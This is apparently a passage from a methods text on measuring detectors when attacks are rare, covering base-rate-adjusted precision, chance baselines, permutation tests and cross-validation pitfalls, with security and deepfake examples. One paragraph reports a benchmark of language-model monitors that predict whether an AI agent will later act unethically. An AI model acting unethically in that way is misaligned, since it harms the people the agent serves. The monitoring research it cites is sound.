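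McDermott and colleagues show how each area weights errors, but the right weighting depends on how people will use the detector. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. They prefer the AUROC when misses are more harmful or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used.

This advice understates how much the rarity of attacks matters in security. In Ulvila and Gaffney's example, attacks were so rare that the lowest-cost setting had a very low FPR, even though misses were far costlier than false alarms, a condition that would seem to favour the AUROC. Only the very top of the ranking mattered, and the AUROC gives most of its weight to errors further down.

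The AUPRC emphasises the highest-scored cases, but how strongly depends on the base rate of the test set. On a balanced test set, lowering the example detector's FPR from 1% to 0.1% at the same TPR raises precision only from 98.9% to 99.9%. On the network, the same change raises precision from 8% to 47%. An AUPRC from a balanced test set therefore increases little with the improvement that matters most on the network.

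### Measures for rare attacks

The simplest remedy is to report precision at a stated base rate, calculated from the TPR and FPR. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this for language-model monitors that predict from an AI agent's early steps whether it will later act unethically. On balanced data, Gemma3-27B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.84 to 0.82). At a base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B's precision was only 0.35, while GPT-5.4's was 1.00. However, GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical cases, while Gemma3-27B missed only 14%. The 8% is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, used because nobody knows how often agents misbehave.

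Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, extend the idea to measures that cover many thresholds. They choose a reference base rate, π_ref, and count each false positive as if the test set had that base rate instead of its own, π_test:

weight = π_test / (1 − π_test) × (1 − π_ref) / π_ref

recalculated precision = TP / (TP + weight × FP)

For the example detector's balanced test and a reference base rate of 0.001, the weight is 999, so the ten false positives count as 9,990 and precision is 8.3%, the same as on the network. Repeating this at every threshold and averaging precision over recall gives a recalculated average precision. The same adjustment works for F1, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses it in a study of methods for finding concepts inside language models.

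Siblini and colleagues tested their formula on credit-card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. It gave nearly the same values as an older method that randomly discards items until the test set has the desired base rate, then averages the results over many such samples. The formula needs no repeated sampling. In synthetic data where only the base rate changed, the measures recalculated with the formula stayed almost constant, while the ordinary ones changed a lot.

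The reference rate should be chosen carefully because it can change which model ranks first. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, average precision recalculated to a base rate of 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the lowest base rate expected in deployment. Recalculation corrects only for a prior shift, not for a lack of data. If a small test set happens to contain no false positives above some threshold, precision at that threshold stays at 100% whatever weight is used.

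Another option is to report the TPR at a fixed FPR. The owner of the example network, who needs an FPR of about 0.0009 for 50% precision, could ask each supplier what share of attacks its detector catches at that FPR. If two detectors have the same FPR, the one with the higher TPR has higher precision at every base rate. The owner can therefore compare detectors without knowing the exact base rate, but needs a rough estimate of it to choose a sensible FPR.

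Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen FPR, so it covers a range of low FPRs instead of a single value. The area is often rescaled to make results easier to compare. Richardson and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 and could distinguish two classifiers with similar full AUROCs, and the result didn't change with the class ratio. But an FPR of 0.1 would mean 99,900 false alarms a day on the example network. Arp and colleagues advise measuring the area only up to a "tractable" FPR, which on that network would have to be far below 0.1.

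Van Calster and colleagues object to partial AUROC because the acceptable error rate depends on the base rate and on the detector's other error rate, so a fixed limit isn't based on the consequences of a decision. They are right about limits chosen by habit. The objection is weaker when a security team derives the limit from the number of alarms it can investigate, but partial AUROC still averages over many thresholds when the team will use only one.

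### Equal accuracy, unequal alarms

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) show in *Fusion Under Component Failure* how much a balanced test can conceal. They tested detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 synthetic faces. One detector, AIDE-PROGAN, was also part of their ensemble, which combined five scores from three detectors.

| Measure | AIDE-PROGAN | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
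| Accuracy, balanced test | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| F1, balanced test | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| TPR | 0.901 | 0.960 |
| FPR | 0.007 | 0.066 |
| Precision at a 50% base rate | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Precision at a 1% base rate | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Precision at a 0.1% base rate | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The ensemble seems slightly better by F1, but its FPR is 9.4 times that of the single detector, AIDE-PROGAN. If 1% of images are synthetic, 87% of the ensemble's alarms are false, compared with 43% of AIDE-PROGAN's, and the F1 scores are 0.23 for the ensemble and 0.69 for AIDE-PROGAN. AIDE-PROGAN has the higher F1 when fewer than about 47% of images are synthetic.

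AIDE-PROGAN and the ensemble tie in accuracy because accuracy on a balanced test depends on the difference between the TPR and the FPR, which is 0.894 for both, whereas precision depends on their ratio, which is about 129 for AIDE-PROGAN and 15 for the ensemble. AIDE-PROGAN also had the higher AUROC, 0.996 to 0.990, but a buyer could not tell from so small a gap that the ensemble raises nine times as many false alarms.

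Both detectors used a threshold of 0.5, so the comparison partly reflects that choice. A higher threshold would give the ensemble fewer false alarms but also fewer detections. The precision figures are also poor forecasts for other images, because the real and synthetic faces had been compressed with different settings and the detectors may have relied partly on traces of compression. On a second set of 80 screenshots, Singh and colleagues couldn't distinguish any detector's AUROC from 0.5, the chance level.

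Because the base rate is seldom known, a single precision figure can give false confidence. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes testing defences against deepfake fraud on whole interactions, such as a video call in which someone impersonates a chief executive and asks for a bank transfer. It proposes reporting the share of attacks prevented, the share of legitimate interactions left undisturbed, and precision at several base rates. In the paper's hypothetical example, a defence prevents 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate calls undisturbed, so its error rates match those of the example detector.

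| Share of calls that are attacks | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Ho and colleagues have proposed this benchmark but not yet built it. It would include legitimate calls that resemble attacks, such as urgent but genuine requests for money, so that a defence can't succeed just by reacting to urgency. A defence may disturb these calls more often than ordinary ones, so they would calculate precision from an error rate that reflects everyday calls. They also suggest running checks only before high-value decisions. If attacks are more common before such decisions, precision will rise without any change to the defence, unless genuine requests for large transfers also set it off more often than ordinary calls do.

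## What does "better than chance" mean when the classes are unequal?

A program that calls every event on the example network benign catches no attacks, but it is right 99.9% of the time. The detector is right 99.0% of the time, so by accuracy alone it is worse than having no detector.

A chance baseline is the score that a rule with no information about the individual item would get on the same test. With two classes it is tempting to assume a baseline of 50%, but there are many ways to guess, and they score differently. Suppose a rule flags each item with probability g without looking at it. It is right about a malicious item with probability g and about a benign one with probability 1 − g, so its expected accuracy is:

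accuracy = π × g + (1 − π) × (1 − g)

Three choices of g give the usual baselines.

| Rule | g | Accuracy | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer with the larger class | 0 or 1 | larger of π and 1 − π | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Guess in proportion to the classes | π | π² + (1 − π)² | 50% | 82% | 99.8% |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 10% of items are malicious, a detector with 85% accuracy beats a coin flip (50%) and random guessing in proportion to the class frequencies (82%), but loses to a rule that always answers "benign" (90%). "Better than chance" alone could refer to any of these three baselines.

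The sensible baseline is the guesser that scores highest. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general way to find it. The guesser flags a fixed share of the items at random, and the baseline is the best expected score that any share can give. For accuracy, flagging nothing or everything is always best, because the formula above is a straight line in g and so peaks at one end. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule that ignores the items' features can do better on average, provided that the test set is in random order and the measure doesn't depend on that order.

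### Why keep a detector that loses to "always benign"?

The always-benign rule makes 1,000 mistakes a day on the example network, all of them missed attacks. The detector makes 10,090, made up of 100 missed attacks and 9,990 false alarms. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Under Ulvila and Gaffney's cost rule, the detector is still better if a missed attack costs more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm, which is probably true for most organisations.

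A detector has higher accuracy than the always-benign rule only if more than half of its alarms are real, because each true alarm corrects one of the rule's mistakes and each false alarm adds a new one. Many useful detectors don't meet this condition when attacks are rare.

Balanced accuracy gives a fairer comparison. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, explains it with a bookmaker who offers fair odds. The player bets one coin on the class of each item, and a correct bet pays more when the class is rarer. On the example network, a correct "malicious" bet pays 1,000 coins and a correct "benign" bet pays 1.001. A player who always bets "benign" wins back exactly the million coins staked. A player who follows the detector wins 900,000 coins on the attacks it catches and 990,000 on the benign events it labels correctly, a profit of 890,000 after subtracting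 the stake. A player profits only if the balanced accuracy of the bets is above 0.5.

### Baselines for the other measures

A rule that flags a random fraction g of items flags malicious and benign items at the same rate, so its TPR and FPR both equal g. Substituting g for TPR and FPR in the formulas for the other measures gives their baselines. The table shows the highest expected score that guessing can achieve.

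| Measure | Chance baseline | π = 0.5 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MCC, Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | π | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| AUPRC | about π | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| F1 | 2π / (1 + π) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

The TPR is missing because its baseline is useless. A rule that flags everything has a TPR of 1.

For F1, the best guessing strategy is to flag everything, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π. Guessing in proportion to the classes gives an F1 of only π. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying human morals and values, uses proportional guessing and reports a baseline of 0.1923. Flagging everything at the same base rate would score 0.32, so a model with an F1 of 0.25 would beat the reported baseline but still do worse than flagging everything.

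An F1 score means little without its baseline. The example detector's F1 of 0.15 on the network is about 75 times what guessing can achieve there, while an F1 of 0.65 on a balanced test is worse than flagging everything. Trained models sometimes score below the baseline of flagging everything. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on records of 303 heart patients, 139 of whom had heart disease. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.63, and two of the five algorithms, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, scored less. The test set held only about 30 patients, so bad luck may explain some of the shortfall.

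Cohen's kappa builds the correction for guessing into the measure. If q is the share of items that the detector flags, random flags at the same rate would have this accuracy:

expected accuracy = q × π + (1 − q) × (1 − π)

kappa = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy)

Kappa is therefore the share of the possible improvement over random flags that the detector achieves. The always-benign rule gets exactly 0. On the network, the example detector has an accuracy of 98.99% and random flags would have 98.81%, so kappa is 0.15, compared with 0.89 on the balanced test. A fixed chance level makes kappa easier to read, but kappa still depends on the base rate.

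The AUROC baseline is 0.5 because a random score is as likely to rank a benign item above a malicious one as the reverse. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives the baseline for the AUPRC. If the ranking is random, any share of the list taken from the top contains positives at the base rate, π, so precision is π at every threshold and the AUPRC is also π. This result is exact only for large test sets. For ten files in random order, two of them malicious, the expected average precision is 0.37, not 0.2, because a malicious file that lands first by chance raises it sharply.

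Opitz calls a measure "chance corrected" if the best score a random rule can get depends only on the number of classes. The plain average of the two classes' F1 scores meets this definition, because guessing scores at most 0.5 however unequal the classes are. The weighted F1 doesn't meet it, and if 3% of items are attacks, a rule that labels everything benign scores 0.955. A published weighted F1 of 0.97 on such a dataset would be a small improvement on that rule.

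### How far above the baseline is far enough?

These baselines are long-run averages, and a guesser can beat them by luck on a small test. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) measured how often this happens. They generated 100 datasets of noise with arbitrary class labels and ran 10-fold cross-validation with three kinds of classifier. Chance accuracy was 50%, but with fewer than 100 items some accuracies reached 70%. Using five folds or repeating the procedure 20 times with new folds made little difference, and holding out one item at a time made the accuracies more variable. None of these changes adds items, so they can't remove the luck in which items the dataset contains.

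The binomial distribution gives a threshold for ruling out luck. If a guesser is right about each of n items with probability p, independently, the probability of at least z correct answers is:

P(z or more correct) = sum from i = z to n of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. A result beats chance at the 5% level if a guesser would have less than a 5% probability of doing at least as well. For two equal classes, Combrisson and Jerbi calculate that accuracy must exceed 70% with 20 test items, 58% with 100, 56% with 200 and 53.6% with 500.

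Now suppose the 200 items come from a population that is 90% benign. The best guesser has p = 0.9 and gets 180 right on average. It has a 5.7% chance of getting at least 187 right and a 3.2% chance of getting at least 188 right. A detector therefore has to get at least 188 right, an accuracy of 94%, to beat chance at the 5% level. An accuracy of 93%, which would be far beyond luck on a balanced test of this size, falls short of that threshold.

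The method fails when attacks are very rare. If only 0.1% of items are malicious, the always-benign rule has an 82% chance of getting all 200 items right, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a classifier has skill.

A detector can be less accurate than the always-benign rule and still do better than chance. Suppose a test has 180 benign and 20 malicious items, and a detector flags 40 items, including 18 of the malicious ones. Its accuracy is 88%, below the always-benign rule's 90%. But 40 random flags would catch about four malicious items, and the chance of catching 18 or more is less than one in a billion. The detector's flags clearly carry information about which items are malicious, even though they lead to more errors than flagging nothing would. To find out whether there is any signal, a researcher should test the difference between the TPR and the FPR, or another measure with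 a fixed chance level, instead of accuracy.

### Why fold scores are not independent trials

The binomial formula assumes that whether one answer is correct doesn't depend on whether the others are. That is reasonable when one trained model is tested on new, unrelated items, but cross-validation trains several models on overlapping data. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, so an unusual item in the shared data can lead both models to make the same mistakes.

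A simple t-test treats the scores from the ten folds as ten independent experiments, so it tends to overstate the certainty of the result. Combrisson and Jerbi cite research showing that the binomial formula can also give p-values that are too small when applied to cross-validated accuracy, especially with fewer than 100 items. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a score at least as high as the one observed. In their own noise data, thresholds from a method that allows for the overlap were only slightly stricter than the binomial ones, and the gap soon vanished as the datasets grew. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) give the usual advice to use a binomial test without cross-validation and a permutation test with it.

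### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures the chance level instead of calculating it. The researcher shuffles the labels to break any link between them and the items, then scores the same procedure on the shuffled data.

1. Run the whole procedure on the real data and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items. The features stay as they were, and so does the number of malicious labels.
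3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled data, with new training, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 99 times.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

The p-value is 1/100 if none of the 99 shuffled scores reaches the real one, and 5/100 if four do. The method works for any measure, including F1 and AUPRC, and needs no formula for the baseline. Its main drawback is computing time, since 99 shuffles of a 10-fold procedure require training 990 models.

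The labels have to be shuffled before training. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two versions of the test. Shuffling only the test labels tests whether one particular trained model beats chance, while retraining after every shuffle tests whether the procedure can produce a model that does. The paper recommends the second version for testing whether the two classes differ at all. The choice matters a lot if the procedure is flawed. For example, if a researcher picks the most promising features using the labels of the entire dataset and only then splits it into folds, this leakage can produce a high score on pure noise. If every shuffled run repeats the feature selection, the shuffled scores will be inflated too, and the real score will no longer stand out.

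In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) use the label shuffle to test whether the classifier has found a real link between the features and the classes. They add a second test that shuffles each feature's values among items of the same class. This preserves how each feature differs between malicious and benign items but breaks the connections between features. If the score barely falls, the classifier wasn't relying on combinations of features, and a simpler model might do as well.

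### When the shuffle must respect groups or time

An ordinary shuffle assumes any label could equally have belonged to any item. Security data often violates this assumption, because many records come from the same attack campaign, computer or software family and share a label.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 network records from 20 sources, ten entirely malicious and ten entirely benign. With random folds, a model can learn to recognise each source and recall its label, scoring 99% without learning anything about attacks in general. Shuffling the labels record by record mixes both labels within every source, so recognising the source no longer helps. The shuffled scores fall to about 50%, which makes the 99% look highly significant. If the researcher instead shuffles labels between whole sources, records from the same source still share a label and the model can use the source as well as before.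 The shuffled scores then stay near 99%, which is the correct chance level for this test, so the detector hasn't beaten chance.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) discusses the same problem in medical data with many recordings per person. Shuffling individual recordings breaks their link to both the disease and the person, so the test can't show whether the model used signs of the disease or of the person's identity. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), which trains classifiers to check statistical software, shows that the error can affect the p-value itself. When there is nothing to find, a valid test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time, below 0.10 about 10%, and so on. Shuffling labels across batches of related examples did not produce that pattern, but a shuffle designed around the batches did.

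How to shuffle the labels depends on whether they vary within a group. If every record in a group has the same label, whole groups should swap labels. If each group contains both classes, as when several companies each contribute attacks and ordinary traffic, labels should move only within a group. Each company then keeps its own base rate, so the test shows whether the model predicts better than it could from the company alone.

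The shuffle should also account for time. If most attacks in a dataset date from March, a model can score well by recognising events from March, perhaps by a software version that was current then. If labels are shuffled only within each month, models trained on the shuffled labels can still use the month to predict attacks, so only a model that can tell attacks from benign events in the same month will beat them. If attacks also come in bursts, the researcher can move whole days or weeks of labels together.

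A permutation test that keeps groups intact can show how little independent evidence some datasets contain. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) permutes the labels of whole buckets of data and notes that the p-value can't fall below 1/M, where M is the number of distinct ways to assign the labels. With six sources, three of them malicious, there are 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05, even if each source supplies a million records. With four sources, two of them malicious, the limit is 1/6.

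### How can cross-validation score below chance?

A model that has learned nothing should score about 0.5 on AUROC, but it can score far lower under leave-one-out cross-validation. This method trains on all items but one, tests on that item, and repeats until every item has been tested once. Researchers use it on small datasets because it keeps nearly all the data for training.

In the toy dataset of ten malicious and ten benign files, each file is held out in turn and the other 19 form the training set. When the held-out file is malicious, nine of the 19 training files (47.4%) are malicious. When it is benign, ten of the 19 (52.6%) are malicious. The larger class in the training set is therefore always the opposite of the held-out file's class, so a rule that predicts the larger class gets all 20 files wrong, an accuracy of 0%.

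Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that with N items, the share of positives in the training set is 1/(N − 1) lower when the held-out item is positive than when it is negative. The difference is tiny in a large dataset, but it is always in the same direction. A model that finds no useful pattern tends to predict something close to the training average. With 10 malicious and 10 benign files, it gives each held-out malicious file a score of about 0.474 and each benign one about 0.526. When these scores are pooled into one ranking, every benign file ranks above every malicious one, and the AUROC is 0.

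Austin and colleagues tested this on random data, where any fair evaluation should give an AUROC of 0.5. Logistic regression, a standard model that outputs probabilities, averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.48, because their predictions were further from the training average. Because of the same flaw, a dummy rule that ignored the test item and returned the negative of the training average had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on every dataset.

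Larger folds weaken the effect but don't remove it. In datasets of 250 to 300 items, the dummy rule averaged 0.55 when 100 items were held out. Unequal classes strengthen the effect. With four items held out, the rule averaged 0.76 on balanced data and 0.88 when one class made up 10% of the data.

The correction is to remove one more item from each training set, chosen at random from the opposite class to the held-out item. In the toy dataset, every model then trains on nine malicious and nine benign files. On random data, this brought both logistic regression and the dummy rule back to about 0.5. Stratified folds also solve the problem if every fold can have exactly the same class mix. Folds of five items work when 20% of the items are positive, because each fold gets one positive item. When 10% are positive, each fold would need half a positive item, and the AUROCs stayed below 0.45.

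The bias also matters on real data. Austin and colleagues cut 49 public datasets to 50 items each and found that the correction raised logistic regression's median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. In four analyses based on published medical studies, the gains were at most about 0.02. The bias can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, pulls predictions towards the average, so leave-one-out tests score strongly regularised models too low and favour more complicated ones.

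This matters little for stratified 10-fold tests on many thousands of files. It matters more for datasets with only a handful of attack campaigns, where researchers would naturally hold out one campaign at a time. Removing a malicious campaign lowers the share of malicious items in the training set, just as removing a malicious file does. A permutation test that repeats the same splits will reveal the problem, because the scores with shuffled labels will also average below 0.5. An AUROC of 0.5 could even be evidence of a signal if the shuffled runs average 0.23.

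### What a score above or at chance means

A result reliably above chance shows that something in the dataset is related to the labels, but the relationship may be an accident of how the data was collected. In the face-image test by Singh and colleagues, the real and synthetic images had been compressed with different settings, so a detector that recognised only the compression would easily pass a permutation test. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both such artefacts and genuine signs of forgery, so the test can't distinguish between them.

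With enough data, even a very weak detector will beat chance by a statistically significant margin, so significance does not imply usefulness. Suppose a detector flags 1.1% of malicious events and 1.0% of benign ones, in a test with a million of each. That difference is very unlikely to be luck. On the example network, though, an analyst would find one real attack in every 909 alarms, compared with one in every 1,000 events picked at random.

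Researchers can avoid this confusion by setting a separate standard for usefulness. In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026) asked patients who could barely move or respond to imagine one of two movements, and trained a classifier to identify the movement from their brain activity. Over 90 attempts, guessing would exceed about 62% accuracy only 1% of the time, but the researchers required 70% for reliable control. A security team could do the same by choosing a minimum TPR at the FPR it can tolerate.

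A score at chance on new data is just as easy to misread. Mari, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, recorded the brain activity of 62 people as they looked at photographs. In cross-validation, their models distinguished faces in pain from neutral faces with 67% accuracy, and painful from harmless scenes with 61%. Neither model beat chance on new recordings from 27 of the same people, made about two months later on average. The new data included about 3,400 recordings for the faces alone, so a small test set doesn't obviously explain the result. A third model, which only had to tell faces from scenes, fell from 78% to 66% but stayed above chance, so the new recordings were usable for at least that task.

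The failure shows that what these two models had learned did not carry over, but brain activity may still contain information about what people saw. Mari and colleagues cite a study that used a different kind of brain scan and reached 80% for faces and 88% for scenes, although those figures also come from cross-validation.

The same holds for a malware detector that falls to chance on a second dataset. Its accuracy may have fallen only because the scores shifted relative to the threshold, in which case the AUROC will still be above 0.5. If the AUROC is also at chance, the researcher can train a new model on part of the second dataset and test it on sources or periods left out of training. If the new model succeeds, the task was possible and the old model failed to transfer. If it fails, the features may hold no signal, or this kind of model may be unable to use the signal they hold.

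## What does k-fold cross-validation estimate?

Cross-validation assumes that every item in the dataset, and every item the classifier is later used on, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Sharing a distribution means having the same base rate, the same mix of easy and hard items within each class, and the same relationship between features and labels. Items that come in related batches, such as a thousand records from one attack, are not independent.

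Cross-validation is sound if the items in the dataset come from the same distribution as future ones. A model trained on nine of ten folds is tested on the tenth, which it was not trained on, so apart from luck, its error rate there is the same as it will be on future items. Cross-validation averages ten such measurements.

Security data often violates the assumption because its base rates are unrealistic, attacks change, and records reveal their source. But cross-validation has limits even on ideal data.

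### The average model and the model in hand

Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models and discards them. The developer then trains a final model on the whole dataset and deploys it. The cross-validated error could therefore estimate either the error of this final model or the average error of the models that the same method would produce from many datasets of the same size. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, note that people who deploy a model usually care about that model's error, while researchers who compare algorithms care about the average.

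Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, prove that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to different training sets more accurately than the error of the particular model, in the special case of ordinary linear regression with a truly linear relationship, normally distributed noise and squared error. In this case, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, and the model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients. For a given set of features, the residuals and coefficients are statistically independent, so a low cross-validated error is no sign that this particular model is better than usual.

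Suppose two laboratories study the same items but measure the outcomes separately, each with its own random noise. Each fits and cross-validates a model. In this special case, the first laboratory's result estimates the performance of the second laboratory's model exactly as well as it estimates the performance of its own.

The proof doesn't cover classifiers, but Bates and colleagues found similar behaviour in simulations of logistic regression, where the cross-validated error and the final model's error were only weakly correlated. According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, the difference between the two targets is often negligible but can be substantial for flexible methods, such as random forests, when there are many features. Many malware detectors fit that description. A buyer who wants to know how well one trained detector performs should test it on new items.

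Cross-validation also tends to understate performance slightly, because its models train on less data than the final one. Each model trains on 90% of the items with ten folds and 80% with five. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 100 items and 20 features, models trained on all the data had an average error of 28.7%, while cross-validation gave 30.4%. If error falls with the number of items n as a + b/n, ten-fold cross-validation overstates the error by b/(9n), which becomes negligible as n grows. The bias matters more when positives are scarce. If a dataset has 15 malicious files, each model in five-fold cross-validation trains on only 12 of them, and three more might help a lot. Using more folds reduces this bias, although leave-one-out cross-validation can introduce the class-mix bias that Austin and colleagues described.

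### Why are the usual error bars too narrow?

A 90% confidence interval should contain the true error in 90% of repeated experiments. The usual way to calculate one takes the errors on all n items, finds their standard deviation s, and reports:

mean error ± 1.645 × s / √n

This formula treats the n errors as independent. In cross-validation they aren't, even when the items are, because the models share training data. The true variance of the mean error has three parts:

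variance = a₁ / n + (n/K − 1) / n × a₂ + (n − n/K) / n × a₃

Here K is the number of folds, a₁ is the variance of a single item's error, a₂ is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between two errors in different folds. The usual interval is calculated from a₁ / n alone. The covariances are typically positive, and even tiny ones matter because there are many pairs of items. With 1,000 items and ten folds, a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of errors doubles the variance, so the interval should be about 1.4 times as wide. Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that there is no unbiased estimator of this variance from a single run of cross-validation.

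In their main illustration, with 90 items and 1,000 features, 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%.

Their remedy is nested cross-validation, which measures how far cross-validation tends to be from the truth.

1. Split the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimated error.
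3. Train one model on all the remaining folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two errors.
5. Subtract the part of that squared difference that comes from luck in the fold set aside, estimated as the variance of its items' errors divided by their number.
6. Repeat with every fold and with many random splits, and average the results.

The average estimates the squared error of cross-validation. The square root of that average, slightly adjusted for dataset size, replaces s / √n in the interval. Bates and colleagues used 200 random splits. The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the final model's true error; they should miss it 10% of the time.

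| Data | Ordinary intervals missed | Nested intervals missed | Width of nested intervals relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 items, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Simulated, 200 items, 1,000 features | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Simulated, 90 items, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| Crop types from radar and optical images, 100 items | 12% | 9% | 1.52 |
| Crime rates of US communities, 50 items | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |

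Nested intervals are better in every row but still miss too often in the hardest cases. They also take a lot of computation. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, calculate that five folds and 200 splits require training 3,000 models. They derive a formula that requires training only one, but it applies to certain regression models with squared error, not to random forests or neural networks. The method also requires a score averaged over individual items, such as accuracy, so it can't be applied directly to F1 or AUROC.

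The datasets in these examples are small, and the problem shrinks as datasets grow relative to the number of features. But many researchers calculate intervals from the spread of a few fold scores, and these can be unreliable on larger datasets too. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested this practice with five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 public datasets, half of which had more than 1,900 items. Intervals that should have covered the true value 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from using the multiplier 1.96, which suits large samples, when five scores would need 2.78 even if they were independent.

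### What happens to the folds when positives are rare?

When positives are rare, a random fold may contain none, which leaves recall and AUROC undefined for that fold. If a researcher shuffles a large dataset with 15 positives into ten folds, there is about a 95% chance that at least one fold will have no positives. Stratifying the folds by class prevents this.

But stratified folds keep the class ratio set by whoever collected the data, so similar scores across folds can be falsely reassuring. If 10% of a dataset is malicious, the example detector's precision will be about 91% in every fold, but only 8.3% on the example network.

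Researchers also have to choose how to combine the results from the folds into one score. The choice doesn't affect accuracy if the folds are equal in size, but it can change F1 a lot. Forman and Scholz (2010) show this in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* with a text classifier tested on 1,504 items, of which 15 were positive.

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
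|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |

The average of the four F1 scores is 69%. Averaging precision and recall across the folds, then calculating F1 from those averages, gives 73%. Adding up the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one missed positive, for an F1 of 58%. All three use the same predictions. The averages are higher because fold 1, with no false positives, counts as much as fold 3, with 13.

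Averaging F1 across folds can also lower the score. In another of their examples, the classifier flagged nothing in one of four folds, so precision there was undefined. Counting that fold's F1 as zero gave an average of 67%, skipping the fold gave 89%, and pooling the counts gave 77%. Software may skip such folds without warning, which raises a classifier's score when it flags nothing in a fold.

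Forman and Scholz then simulated ten-fold tests a million times with a classifier whose true F1 they knew. Pooling the counts was almost unbiased, while the other methods could be far from the true value when positives were rare. They therefore recommend pooling for F1.

For AUROC, they instead recommend calculating it in each fold and then averaging. Each fold's scores come from a different model, so a score of 0.7 from one model may mean the same as 0.5 from another. In their example, the average AUROC was 92%, but ranking all the scores together gave 80%. A paper that reports a cross-validated F1 or AUROC should state which method it used. Neither method makes up for having only 15 positives, since one more missed attack would lower recall by almost seven percentage points.

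### How does information leak from test items into training?

Leakage breaks the separation between training and test items that makes cross-validation work. It can happen before the split, when researchers process the whole dataset, or after it, when they use the test results to make choices.

**Preprocessing.** Before training, researchers often rescale features or weight words by rarity. If they calculate the scaling factors and word weights from the whole dataset, the test items influence the training data. They can avoid this by calculating them from the training folds alone and applying them unchanged to the test fold. Arp and colleagues found such mistakes common in security papers, but the effect may be small. Roth added various faults to otherwise correct five-fold tests and measured the average rise in AUROC.

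| Fault | Average rise in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scaling and similar steps fitted on all data | at most 0.005 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Selecting features on all data, where features are many relative to items | 0.018 |
| Choosing the best model settings by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |

Selecting features using the whole dataset does more harm than scaling with it, because selection usually uses the labels. Roth's datasets were tables of numbers, and he leaves open whether the results extend to text, images or grouped data. It would be risky to assume that features a neural network learns from the whole dataset do as little harm as a scaling factor.

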